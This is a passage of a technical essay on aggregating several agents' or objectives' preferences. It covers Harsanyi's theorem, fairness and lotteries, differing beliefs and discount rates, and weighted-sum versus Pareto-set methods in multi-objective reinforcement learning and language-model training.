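The aggregate's utility must then be a weighted sum of the agents' utilities, plus a constant:

$$U = c + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i u_i$$

The proof first shows that the aggregate's expected utility depends only on the agents' expected utilities. If each agent has the same expected utility for two lotteries, every agent is indifferent between them, so by premise 3 the aggregate is too. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each agent's expected utility is halfway between its expected utilities for the two, and by premise 2 the same is true of the aggregate. A biased coin gives other proportions. The aggregate's utility therefore changes at a constant rate along any straight line from one set of agents' utilities to another. Only a weighted sum of the agents' utilities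 plus a constant has this property.

Premise 3 allows negative weights. Pitis accepts them because they let the aggregate run counter to a sociopath's wishes when everyone else is indifferent. Hänni and Popper (2023), in *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, instead require the aggregate to rank one lottery at least as high as another whenever every agent does, which excludes negative weights.

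*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* derives premise 3 from a premise that is harder to reject, that the aggregate prefers whatever every agent strictly prefers. This answers the objection that an aggregate does no harm by having a preference where nobody else has one. The derivation needs a pair of options, such as X and Z, where everyone strictly prefers the first. Suppose all three agents are indifferent between lotteries L and M. If we mix a small chance of X into L and the same chance of Z into M, everyone prefers the mixture with X, so the aggregate must as well. This is true however small the chance is, so by continuity the aggregate can't prefer M to L. Swapping L and M in the argument shows that it can't prefer L to M either.

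*Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) reaches essentially the same conclusion without assuming completeness or continuity. It adds a condition on incomplete preferences and allows utilities to be lists of numbers. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) also covers incomplete preferences, and characterises rules that satisfy forms of unanimity that earlier rules did not.

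The theorem doesn't determine the weights. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out that the theorem can't guarantee equal weights unless the scale of each agent's utilities is meaningful. Hänni and Popper note that, under moral uncertainty, a sum weighted by credence satisfies the theorem, but so does My Favourite Theory, which gives one theory a weight of 1 and the rest 0.

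Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weights, which Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, call the Impartial Observer Theorem. The observer imagines an equal chance of being each member of the group, with that member's preferences, and evaluates the options as lotteries. In the running example, this gives W an expected utility of 70, its arithmetic mean. John Rawls denied that ignorance justifies assigning equal probabilities. Mongin and Pivato add that if observers may form their own probabilities, different impartial observers will reach different weights.

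### What a curved mean gives up

Under risk, we can apply a mean in two ways. The *ex post* method computes the mean for each possible outcome and then takes the expected value of those means. The *ex ante* method computes each agent's expected utility and then takes the mean. The order affects the geometric mean but not the arithmetic mean. The table compares X with a lottery that gives W with probability 36% and Y otherwise, and W with a lottery that gives W with probability 2/3 and Y otherwise.

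| | X | 36% W, 64% Y | W | 2/3 W, 1/3 Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utilities of A, B, C | 60, 60, 29 | 61.6, 61.6, 29.2 | 100, 100, 10 | 80, 80, 20 |
| Arithmetic mean | 49.7 | 50.8 | 70 | 60 |
| Geometric mean, ex post | 47.1 | 42.3 | 46.4 | 44.3 |
| Geometric mean, ex ante | 47.1 | 48.0 | 46.4 | 50.4 |

Ex post, the geometric mean violates unanimity because it ranks X above the 36% lottery, although all three agents prefer the lottery. The same happens for any chance of W between 33.3% and 36.7%. No weighted sum with positive weights ranks X first, because these lotteries score higher than X under every such sum.

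Applied ex ante, the geometric mean respects unanimity but violates independence. It ranks W above Y, so independence requires it to rank W above any mixture of the two. Instead it ranks the two-thirds lottery above both. After the draw, the group has either W, worth 46.4, or Y, worth 40, but another draw would again be worth 50.4, so under this rule the group should draw again after every result. If each draw cost a small fee, the group could keep paying indefinitely, as in a money pump.

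Researchers in reinforcement learning face the same choice. Kim and colleagues write that they generally prefer the ex post method, which they call expected scalarised returns, when a single run of a policy matters most. The ex ante method suits policies that run many times while rewards accumulate. In the example, if the group makes the choice 100 times and utilities add up, picking W 36 times and Y 64 times gives A and B 6,160 each and C 2,920. Picking X every time gives all three less, with 6,000 each for A and B and 2,900 for C. X is therefore hard to defend here, and picking W two-thirds of the time becomes a way of taking turns that nobody needs to renegotiate.

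The conflict also depends on what the numbers measure. *Lessons from economics* distinguishes between "utility" as a person's wellbeing and "utility" as a number that represents the person's preferences. Suppose the table in the first section measured wellbeing, and each agent were risk-averse and maximised the expected logarithm of their wellbeing. A and B would value the 36% lottery as much as a guaranteed 55.6, which is less than the 60 they get from X, and C would value it as much as a guaranteed 24.3, which is less than 29. All three would prefer X. The sum of the expected logarithms would also favour X, and it would satisfy Harsanyi's theorem because the logarithms would be the agents' expected-utility numbers.

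More generally, a power mean of wellbeing with exponent p agrees with the theorem if the agents' own attitudes to risk have the same curvature and the aggregate takes the expected value of the sum Σ u^p/p. But we derived C's numbers from C's choices among lotteries, so they already include C's attitude to risk, and taking their geometric mean curves them a second time. Pitis points out that if the function applied to the utilities isn't linear, the individual and aggregate numbers can't both be expected-utility numbers. Sen's dispute with Harsanyi was also about what these numbers mean. Mongin and Pivato report that Sen denied that Harsanyi's weighted sum was utilitarian, for reasons connected with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory.

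### Fairness and the case for breaking an axiom

Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's second premise in 1967. *Assessing risky social decisions* (Fleurbaey, 2006) uses three lotteries that depend on a fair coin to explain the problem.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ann always wins | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 1, Bob 0 |
| One winner by coin toss | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 1 |
| Shared fate | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Ann 0, Bob 0 |

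The expected sum is 1 in every row, so an equally weighted sum ranks all three lotteries equally. But tossing a coin for the prize seems fairer than giving it to Ann, and the shared fate seems better still, because neither person ends up worse off than the other. An impartial ex post rule ranks the first two rows equally because exactly one person wins in each, and an ex ante rule ranks the last two equally because Ann and Bob each have an even chance in both.

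Peter Hammond replied that a group that prefers tossing a coin will always want to toss again, because after each toss somebody is about to receive the prize and another toss would seem fairer. The two-thirds lottery has the same problem under the ex ante geometric mean. Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal avoided it by letting the ranking depend on the past. A group that has already held a fair draw then has no reason to hold another, and C has to accept W if W comes up. The drawback is that two groups with the same future options may rank them differently because of what happened earlier.

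John Broome's answer is to keep the axioms and put fairness into the utilities. Losing by a fair draw is then better for C than losing by decree, so "W by lot" and "W by decree" are different outcomes. The 36% lottery causes no difficulty, because the sum already ranks it above X. The two-thirds lottery has an expected sum of 180 and W has 210, so the lottery beats W only if the fairness of the draw is worth more than 30 points to the three agents together. Nobody has a reason to draw again, because a second draw adds no fairness.

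I find this the most natural explanation of why people toss coins, but it weakens the axioms. Fleurbaey notes that independence rules out little once the description of an outcome includes its history. Almost any pattern of choices can satisfy independence if we may redescribe the outcomes.

Fleurbaey defends the ex post method. He imagines an evaluator who knows how every lottery will turn out. In the coin toss for one prize, this evaluator knows that one person will win and the other will lose and, being impartial, doesn't care which. The toss only creates the illusion that both can win, so Fleurbaey considers it no better than giving Ann the prize if an earlier toss selected her. In the shared fate, the evaluator doesn't know whether both will win or both will lose, and Fleurbaey would follow the agents' own attitudes to risk.

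The argument applies to the 36% lottery. Someone who uses the geometric mean prefers X if they know that W will come up, by 47.1 to 46.4, and also if they know that Y will, by 47.1 to 40. Not knowing which will come up seems to be no reason to change the verdict. Prioritarians who apply a concave function to each person's final wellbeing can make the same argument. If they use logarithms, they would treat the lottery as equivalent to 42.2 for everyone, and so prefer X.

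However, all three agents know the odds and still want the lottery. Their agreement doesn't rest on a mistake, so choosing X means overruling them to get a distribution none of them would choose. This is easier to justify when the evaluator's task is to limit inequality than when the aggregate is supposed to act on the agents' behalf.

Ex post rules also conflict with some common intuitions about disasters. Suppose we prefer exposing two people to independent 50% risks of death to the certain death of one of them. Compared with the certain death, the preferred option moves a quarter of the probability from one death to none, and another quarter from one death to two. Repeating this step gives a 50% chance that both die and a 50% chance that neither does. An expected-utility rule that counts only the number of deaths must approve of both steps or neither. Yet according to Ralph Keeney's work,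 which Fleurbaey discusses, many people would rather have one certain death than an even chance of two deaths or none.

Elchanan Ben-Porath and colleagues instead propose a weighted sum of an ex ante and an ex post criterion, which can rank Diamond's three lotteries as intuition suggests. But an equal mix of the two geometric means has the problems of both. It ranks X above the 36% lottery, by 47.1 to 45.2, and the two-thirds lottery above W, by 47.3 to 46.4.

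**Geometric rationality.** The mathematician Scott Garrabrant has argued for the geometric mean of expected utilities as a model of rational choice, which means giving up independence. With a weighted geometric mean, the probabilities in the best lottery can change gradually with the weights. In the example, as the combined weight w of A and B rises from 1/3 to 5/6, the chance of W in the best lottery rises steadily from 0 to 1, and with equal weights it is 2/3. A weighted sum selects Y for certain if w is below 1/3 and W if it is above. At exactly 1/3, it is indifferent between all lotteries over W and Y.

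When the group may choose any lottery over the options and all utilities are positive, every Pareto-optimal lottery maximises some weighted geometric mean of the agents' expected utilities. If all the weights are positive, only one combination of expected utilities maximises that mean. Every Pareto-optimal lottery also maximises some weighted sum, but a weighted sum can't single out a compromise on a flat stretch of the Pareto frontier like the one between W and Y.

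This matters when agents must agree to be merged. In an example from the discussion of *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, one agent wants 90% of the universe turned into paperclips and another wants 90% turned into staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning. Both would accept a 50/50 lottery between the two goals, but neither would accept the other's goal for certain. An aggregate that obeys the axioms cannot strictly prefer that lottery to both of its outcomes.

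Hänni and Popper object that the choices of a Nash product are inconsistent with one another. Suppose one decision can give 1 unit to the first theory or 1 to the second, and another can give 2 to the first or 1 to the second. With fallbacks of zero, the product selects an even lottery in both decisions. The first lottery maximises a weighted sum only if the theories have equal weights, and the second only if the second theory has twice the weight of the first.

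The inconsistency can make the result worse if utilities add up across decisions. The two lotteries give the first theory an expected utility of 1.5 and the second an expected utility of 1. Following the second theory in the first decision and the first theory in the second decision yields 2 and 1 instead, which is better for the first theory and no worse for the second. We get this outcome if we maximise the product once over both decisions together. Geometric rationality is therefore much more attractive for agreeing on a whole policy in advance than for making each decision as it comes.

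The agents can also agree to choose by lottery an aggregate that obeys the axioms from then on. They would draw once, with probability 2/3 for weights that favour W and 1/3 for weights that favour Y. All three agents get the expected utilities of the two-thirds lottery, and the chosen aggregate never prefers to draw again. A contributor to the same discussion objected that the aggregate doesn't embody the agents' joint preferences, because they have to settle the lottery before it exists. That seems right, but it may be acceptable for the agents to negotiate the lottery and for the aggregate to carry out the result.

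*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* takes a related approach, averaging the agents' choices instead of their utilities, which requires no common scale. A and B choose W and C chooses Y, so equal weights would again produce the lottery with a two-thirds chance of W.

*Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* credits Garrabrant with the idea that an economy may violate independence and still work. Someone who cares greatly about an event may spend money preparing for it, and then has less influence if it doesn't happen. So adding a chance of the event changes what the economy produces even if the event never occurs. The example is tentative because the essay has no mathematical account of how an economy protects itself from thieves or invaders.

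### Agents with different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) considers an example in which they differ. A robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it is red and Bob is 90% sure that it is green.

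If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet. No fixed weighted sum does as well for both. With fixed weights, the robot gives Alice the whole cake, whatever its colour, if her share of the weight is above two-thirds, gives it to Bob if her share is below one-third, and otherwise splits it.

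Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal by the agents' own beliefs only if the weights can change. The robot must estimate each agent's expected utility using that agent's beliefs, and multiply the agent's initial weight by the probability that the agent gave to the robot's observations so far. If the initial weights are equal and the robot sees a red cake, the weights of Alice and Bob are then in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake instead of half adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the weighted sum for her and subtracts 0.1 × 20 = 2 for Bob, so she gets all of it. If the agents have the same beliefs, the ratio of their weights stays constant, and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's formula.

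The theorem assumes that both agents know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Even then, it isn't obvious that the robot should settle the bet. Whatever the true chance of a red cake, the bet gives Alice and Bob an expected total of 30, while splitting the cake gives them 40, so at least one of them is worse off in expectation than with half a cake. Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*, because opposite beliefs hide a conflict of interests. Pitis notes that such a bargain is socially suboptimal when the aggregating agent has better information than the people it serves.

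Pivato and Tchouante (2022), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, describe several repairs. Itzhak Gilboa and colleagues proposed in 2004 that unanimity should bind the aggregate only when everyone agrees about the relevant probabilities. The aggregate then maximises a weighted sum of the utilities, using a weighted average of the beliefs. An equal average puts the chance of a red cake at 50%, so the bet is worth 15 to each person and the robot splits the cake. But arithmetic averages of beliefs don't fit well with Bayesian updating, and in 2021 Dietrich obtained a similar result using geometric averages instead.

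Pivato and Tchouante weaken the unanimity condition further, applying it only in the limit of a sequence of lotteries whose probabilities the agents come ever closer to agreeing on. For instance, people who disagree about tomorrow's temperature might still agree that its tenth decimal digit is about as likely to be even as odd. The weaker condition still yields a weighted sum of utilities, but it does not determine the aggregate's beliefs. Pivato and Tchouante regard that as an advantage, because what to believe is a factual question and how to weigh people's interests is an ethical one. By contrast, Yves Sprumont kept the full unanimity condition, and the resulting group decisions do not maximise expected utility.

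The choice depends on whom the aggregate serves. Two firms that commission a joint system may insist that it honour their bets, because neither would sign otherwise. A public body responsible for how people actually fare has much less reason to honour such bets.

### Agents with different discount rates

Differences in patience cause a similar failure. Pitis describes an agent who can work or play each day. Play is worth 0.5 if done immediately, and its value halves with each day of delay. Work is worth 0.3 if done immediately, and its value falls by only 10% a day. Adding the two values gives these totals.

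| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to start working tomorrow. But tomorrow the same calculation gives the same answer, so the agent ends up playing every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis rules out such reversals with an axiom of *dynamic consistency*, which requires today's preferences about tomorrow's actions to match tomorrow's preferences. He proves that if every agent affects the result and preferences depend only on the present state, no aggregate can satisfy both this axiom and Harsanyi's premises for arbitrary agents with different discount rates.

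The remedy is to multiply each objective's weight by its discount factor as time passes. After one day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has 0.9. Playing again and then always working is now worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, while always working is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the agent keeps to the plan. This makes the rewards *non-Markovian*, meaning they depend on the history as well as the current state and action, but a program needs to store only one extra number per objective.

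This makes the agent consistent by giving the first day's preferences control over all later ones. If each period is a new generation, its members may reasonably ask why they should carry out their ancestors' plan. Pitis suggests *historical discounting*, which moves the weights partway back towards current preferences at each step. In a simulation, preferences shift over ten steps from daily play to occasional play. By the first day's standards, full commitment to the original plan is worth 3.20, no commitment is worth 2.64, and keeping 90% of the inherited weights at each step is worth 3.11. With the 90% rule, the agent still ends up playing every tenth day, in line with the later preferences.

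### What a single reward function can express

Even if all objectives share the same beliefs and discount rate, an ordinary reward function can't express most ways of combining them. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider a learner with several reward functions and a rule that ranks policies by their expected total on each. They prove that a single reward depending only on the current state and action can reproduce this ranking only if a weighted sum of the original rewards also does.

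The result resembles Harsanyi's theorem but doesn't follow from it. Harsanyi's version covers finitely many outcomes and every lottery over them, but a learner may face infinitely many possible histories, and its policies can produce only some of the lotteries over those histories.

Apart from special cases, the theorem excludes lexicographic priorities, the minimum, counting how many rewards reach a threshold, and maximising one reward subject to a floor on another. For the minimum, the best action may depend on which objective has received less so far, and a reward that ignores history can't reflect this. The minimum is still allowed when one objective never exceeds any other. In the running example, C never gets more than A or B, so the minimum is C's utility.

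Skalse and Abate require the single reward to rank all policies correctly, including poor ones. They do this because learning algorithms in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies they do find. Under a weaker test, the reward would only have to make one chosen policy optimal. Such a reward exists for every policy that always takes the same action in the same state.

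The two-thirds lottery shows the difference between the tests. A weighted sum that gives A and B a combined weight of 1/3 makes this lottery optimal, with a score of 40. But W, Y and every other lottery over the two also score 40, so a learner maximising this sum won't necessarily settle on two-thirds. To aim for that compromise, a designer needs an algorithm that optimises the geometric mean itself or adjusts the weights during training.

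## Weighted scores or a Pareto set

A designer can fix a weight for each objective in advance and maximise the weighted sum, or first find every undominated option (the Pareto set) and then choose among them. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, call these approaches *a priori* and *a posteriori* decision-making. A weighted sum gives one answer with little computation, but someone has to set the weights before seeing how much each agent would lose. The Pareto set shows the trade-offs first, but it can be long, and someone still has to choose from it. Some undominated options don't maximise any weighted sum, so no choice of weights will find them.

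### What a weighted sum can't reach

Let c be C's weight, and let A and B share the remaining 1 − c. A and B have identical utilities, so how they split it doesn't matter. W then scores 100 − 90c, X scores 60 − 31c and Y scores 40. X beats Y only if c is below 0.645, and beats W only if c is above 0.678, so no weights make X the best option. When c passes two-thirds, the choice jumps from W to Y, and A and B lose 60 points each while C gains 30.

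We can see why this happens by plotting A's utility on the horizontal axis and C's on the vertical axis, which puts W at (100, 10), X at (60, 29) and Y at (40, 40). The weights fix the slope of a straight line. To maximise the weighted sum, we move that line up and to the right until it touches only the last option. That option is always on the boundary of the *convex hull*, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the options. The edge of the hull between Y and W passes through (60, 30), one point above X. X is therefore inside the hull, and whatever the weights, the line passes X before it reaches the last of W and Y.

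An option is *supported* if it maximises a weighted sum for some non-negative weights. In the example, W and Y are supported and X isn't. If C's utility for X were 31 instead of 29, X would be supported and would win for any c between 0.656 and 0.690. But an unsupported option isn't necessarily a good compromise. If X gave C only 11, X would still be undominated, but choosing it over W would lower A's and B's utilities by 40 points each and raise C's by only one.

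The problem disappears if the feasible set is *convex*, meaning that every point on a straight line between two feasible points is also feasible. Lotteries make it convex when we judge them by each agent's expected utility. As the previous section showed, all three agents prefer some lotteries between W and Y to X. X then drops out of the Pareto set, and every lottery left in the set maximises some weighted sum. Dividing a budget has the same effect if each agent's utility rises with their share at a constant or falling rate. Lotteries don't help if the group must pick one option once and cares about the final distribution.

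Like the power means with finite exponents, a weighted sum never picks a dominated option if every weight is positive. If an objective has zero weight, gains in it don't change the sum, so a dominated option can tie for first place.

If the set of achievable utilities is convex, every undominated option maximises a weighted sum for some non-negative weights, but some options do so only when an agent's weight is zero. For example, suppose two agents can have any non-negative utilities x and y with x² + y² ≤ 1. The point (1, 0) is undominated, but it maximises the weighted sum only if the second agent's weight is zero.

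### Other ways to score the options

Several other methods can select X. In the table, uᵢ is an option's utility for agent i.

| Method | Rule | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted Chebyshev | minimise the largest wᵢ(zᵢ − uᵢ), where zᵢ is agent i's best available utility | X, with weights 1/40, 1/40 and 1/11 |
| ε-constraint | maximise one uᵢ, subject to uⱼ ≥ εⱼ for every other agent j | X, if we maximise A's utility with a floor of 25 for C |
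| Lexicographic priority | maximise the most important objective, and use the next one only to break ties | Y if C comes first, otherwise W |
| Hypervolume | choose k options that together dominate the largest volume above a reference point | X for k = 1, W and X for k = 2 |

The **weighted Chebyshev** method measures how far each option falls short of an *ideal point* that combines the best available utility for each agent. Here the ideal point is (100, 100, 40), so X's shortfalls are 40, 40 and 11. With the weights in the table, X scores 1, Z 1.36, Y 1.5 and W 2.73, and the lowest score wins. If A and B have equal weights, X wins whenever C's weight is between about 1.3 and 5.5 times theirs, so the weights don't need fine tuning.

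The same method works for any undominated option. We set the weight on each objective to 1 divided by the option's shortfall on that objective, so that every weighted shortfall equals 1. Any option with a lower score would be closer to the ideal point on every objective, and would therefore dominate the original option. If a shortfall is zero, we can move the ideal point slightly further out. To prevent ties with dominated options, we can add a small multiple of the total shortfall to the score.

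*Diffusion Tree Sampling for Inference Time Adaptation of Crystal Generative Models* (2026) traces the method to Bowman in 1976 and treats it as one end of a family of norms:

$$\left(\sum_i \big(w_i(z_i-u_i)\big)^q\right)^{1/q}$$

At q = 1, minimising this expression is the same as maximising the weighted sum. As q goes to infinity, only the largest weighted shortfall counts.

The method assumes that shortfalls are comparable and should be measured against the best available options. If we add an option that gives A and B 200 each and C nothing, the ideal point moves to (200, 200, 40). With the weights unchanged, W now wins with the lowest score, 2.73, against 3.5 for X and 3.64 for the new option. Adding a losing option has changed the winner from X to W, as could also happen under normalisation.

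With the **ε-constraint method**, a floor for C of 10 or less selects W, one above 10 and up to 29 selects X, and one above 29 and up to 40 selects Y. The agents' scores don't need a common scale, because we can state the floor as "at least as good for C as Z". We can reach any undominated option by setting the floors at its own levels.

The drawback of a floor is its sharp cutoff. With a floor of 30 for C, X falls one point short, and no gain to A and B can compensate for that. Above the floor, C's utility has no effect on the choice. If the floors are too high, no option meets them. The result also depends on whether lotteries are available. If a floor of 29 applies to C's expected utility, the best lottery selects W with a probability of 36.7% and Y otherwise. This lottery gives A and B an expected utility of 62 each, compared with 60 from X.

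**Lexicographic priority** also needs no common scale, but it always picks an option that is best for the top objective. X is not the best option for any objective, so no order of priority selects it. When objectives take fine-grained values, exact ties are rare, so the lower objectives hardly ever affect the choice.

An obvious repair is to treat small differences as ties, but this can create a cycle. Suppose C comes first, but we ignore any difference of less than 20 in C's utility and let A decide. A then chooses W over X, where C's utilities differ by 19, and X over Y, where they differ by 11. But Y beats W, because C's utility is 30 higher for Y. We can avoid the cycle by keeping every option within 20 points of C's best and then maximising A's utility. This picks X, but it is the ε-constraint method with a floor on C's utility that depends on which options are available.

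**Hypervolume search** selects a short list, as the portfolios over exponents do. With zero as the reference point, the volume that a single option dominates is the product of its utilities, so for k = 1 the method selects X, as the geometric mean does. For k = 2 it selects W and X, which together dominate a volume of 168,400, compared with 148,000 for W and Y and 122,000 for X and Y. Dominated options such as Z add no volume to a list that contains the option dominating them.

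As with the geometric mean, the agents' units needn't be comparable, but the result depends heavily on the reference point. If C's reference level is 10 instead of zero, W adds no volume and the best pair becomes X and Y. Whoever sets the reference point can therefore remove A's and B's favourite option from the list without mentioning weights.

### How large the Pareto set gets

Computing the whole Pareto set avoids these choices at first, but the set grows quickly with the number of objectives. Let E(n, k) be the expected number of undominated options among n random ones with k independent objectives and no ties. Then

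$$E(n,1)=1,\qquad E(n,k)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{E(i,k-1)}{i}$$

The formula can be derived by sorting the options from best to worst on one objective. Only the options above the i-th one can dominate it, and they already beat it on that objective. It is therefore undominated exactly when none of them dominates it on the other k − 1 objectives. Among the first i options, an average of E(i, k − 1) are undominated on those k − 1 objectives, and each option is equally likely to be one of them, so the i-th is undominated with probability E(i, k − 1)/i. Adding up these probabilities gives the formula. These are the results for 1,000 options.

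| Objectives | Expected number undominated |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 29 |
| 4 | 76 |
| 5 | 157 |
| 10 | 765 |

A person can read through the Pareto set when there are two or three objectives, but with ten independent objectives the dominance test removes less than a quarter of the options. Real objectives are seldom independent, and the size of the set depends on how much they agree. Adding objective B to objective A doesn't enlarge the set if both rank every option the same way, while two exactly opposed objectives leave every option undominated.

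*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* calls it impractical to find every undominated policy in large problems and approximates the *convex coverage set* instead. This set contains only supported policies, so in the example it would contain only W and Y.

The paper also states that the coverage set always contains a best policy under the generalised Gini function, but this is true only if policies can be mixed. Suppose three options give two agents (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). With a Gini weight of 0.8 on the worse-off agent, (4, 4) scores 4 and the others score 2 each. However, (4, 4) is unsupported, because for any weights that add up to 1, its weighted sum is 4 and one of the other options has a weighted sum of at least 5. An even lottery between those two options gives each agent an expected 5, which beats (4, 4) under both the Gini function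 and any weighted sum.

### Acting on an incomplete preference

The Pareto set doesn't determine which option to choose. For a car that should be both fast and safe, standing still and driving at full speed can both be undominated. In the example, the dominance test ranks X above Z and leaves every other pair unranked. If we treat this ranking as the group's preference, it is *incomplete*.

Leaving two options unranked is different from ranking them equally. If W and Y were equally good, raising everyone's utility under Y by one point would make Y better than W. But the dominance test leaves W and the improved Y unranked, because A and B still prefer W and C still prefers Y.

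Critics of incomplete preferences argue that they allow a kind of money pump. Suppose the group holds X and someone offers Y in exchange. The dominance test doesn't rank the two, so the group may accept. It may then trade Y for Z for the same reason, even though all three agents prefer X to Z. Unlike an agent with cyclic preferences, the group had no preference for either trade, so this shows only that it could end up worse off.

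One reply is to add a rule against accepting any option that is worse than one the group has already given up. A group that has traded X for Y then refuses Z. Its preferences remain incomplete, but it never ends up with an option dominated by one it could have kept. However, the group has to remember its past options, and two groups that both hold Y may respond differently to the same offer because one of them used to hold X. A fair draw introduced the same kind of dependence on history in the previous section. I find it easier to accept here because the group remembers only what it gave up.

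Another reply treats each objective as a *subagent* with a veto. The group changes options only if no subagent loses and at least one gains. It moves from Z to X, but from X it refuses both W and Y. Every accepted trade is an improvement, so no sequence of trades can leave the group with an option dominated by one it had before. The drawback is that whoever sets the starting point decides the outcome, since a group that starts with W or Y keeps it.

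When subagents can plan ahead, keeping their vetoes can also leave them all worse off. Suppose the group holds X and will get exactly one offer tomorrow: W with probability 35% or Y with probability 65%. If the subagents keep their vetoes, the group refuses either offer, and their utilities are 60, 60 and 29. If they agree today to accept whichever offer comes, their expected utilities are 61, 61 and 29.5, so all three have a reason to give up their vetoes in advance.

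After that agreement, the group acts as if it maximised a weighted sum with a weight of two-thirds on C, because either trade raises that sum from 39.3 to 40. More generally, if the subagents have the same beliefs and can agree on any mixture of policies, every undominated agreement maximises some weighted sum, in line with Harsanyi's theorem.

This is a stronger argument for completeness than the money pump, but it assumes that the subagents can make binding agreements and agree about the odds. It also doesn't determine the weights. In this example they follow from the available offers, but with other offers the subagents could bargain over them. An incomplete preference seems reasonable for a system that presents a short list to a person, but a system that has to act by itself needs a rule for picking from the list, and that rule settles the conflict between C and the others.

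### Recent comparisons in machine learning

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, compared three methods for multi-objective reinforcement learning on Deep Sea Treasure, a task in which a submarine must travel further to reach more valuable treasure. The ten undominated trade-offs lie on a front that bends inwards between its two extremes. They trained a policy at each of 11 weight settings for both the weighted sum and Chebyshev. The third method, Pareto Q-learning, learns many undominated policies in a single run. The table gives averages over ten trials.

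| Method | Undominated solutions found | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.7 |
| Weighted Chebyshev | 3 | 779.3 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.8 |
| True Pareto set | 10 | 801.8 |

As expected from the geometry, the weighted sum found only the two extreme solutions and missed the other eight. It still reached 97% of the full hypervolume, so reporting only hypervolume would have hidden these omissions.

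Chebyshev's poor result is more surprising, because suitable weights exist for every undominated option. Evenly spaced weights may have missed them. The learner also applies the formula to the rewards it expects from each state onwards, but the largest shortfall over a whole journey isn't the sum of the largest shortfalls at each step. Shah and Jeewa note that the method isn't guaranteed to reach an undominated policy in this setting, and that both weighted methods found some solutions during training but later lost them.

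The order reversed in Four-Room, a larger task with three objectives and 64 weight settings. There the weighted sum reached a hypervolume of 71.4 and Chebyshev reached 49. Pareto Q-learning couldn't be used because it stores values for every combination of state and action, and this task has too many combinations.

Weighted sums are more promising in language-model training, where developers usually penalise a model for moving away from a reference model, with the distance measured by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. Jiang and colleagues prove that, with this penalty, each choice of weights has exactly one best policy and every undominated policy is best for some weights. The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected reward depends linearly on how often it takes each action in each state, and that the possible frequencies form a convex set. It applies to finite problems in which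 every policy visits all the states, and it assumes that training finds the best policy.

Even then, evenly spaced weights can cover the front badly. Suppose a policy chooses between W and Y, the reference policy picks each half the time, and the KL penalty has a coefficient of 5. The best policy picks W with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(60-90c)/5}}$$

If we try weights c = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, eight of the 11 policies pick one option at least 95% of the time. Only the weights 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 give real mixtures.

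Jiang and colleagues' method, SURF, estimates where on the Pareto front each weight's solution will fall, then chooses new weights that should produce evenly spaced solutions. On their version of Deep Sea Treasure, the hypervolume was 0.0039 with SURF and 0.0018 with evenly spaced weights. The longest gap between neighbouring solutions fell from 17.2 to 1.45 times the shortest. Both methods maximise weighted sums, so the improvement came entirely from choosing better weights. On a task that trades fishing against collecting wood, the hypervolume hardly differed, because evenly spaced weights already worked well.

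They also trained a Qwen language model with 0.5 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using one reward for quality and another for factual faithfulness. SURF reached a hypervolume of 4.03, compared with 3.76 for evenly spaced weights. Both figures have a standard deviation of more than 0.3 across batches, so this gain is less certain. Merging the weights of the two models trained on single rewards reached only 0.75.

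How much a weighted sum loses also depends on the rewards. Xiong and Singh ran tests with an exponent of 0.5. With weights of 0.7 on harmlessness and 0.3 on helpfulness, their method ended 0.067 from its target, while the better of two weighted-sum methods ended 0.707 away. For harmlessness and humour, one of the weighted-sum methods came within 0.01 of their method at three of the five weight settings. Only their method aimed at that target, so the large gaps are less informative than the near ties.

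*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* helps separate the effect of the formula from that of the available policies. It starts from Envelope, an algorithm that learns policies for many weighted sums at once, and replaces the sum with the Gini function. The table gives the average hypervolume over five runs, and the units differ between tasks.

| Method | Species conservation | Resource gathering | Web advertising |
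|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (Envelope) | 2.35 | 17.51 | 10.55 |
| Gini function | 2.22 | 16.92 | 10.45 |
| Gini function, with policies that use past rewards | 2.34 | 20.38 | 10.51 |
| Gini function, with policies that use past rewards and randomise | 2.91 | 24.40 | 10.62 |

Changing the formula alone slightly lowered the hypervolume in all three tasks. The gains in the first two tasks came from letting the policy use past rewards and randomise. In web advertising, the differences were much smaller than the variation between runs.

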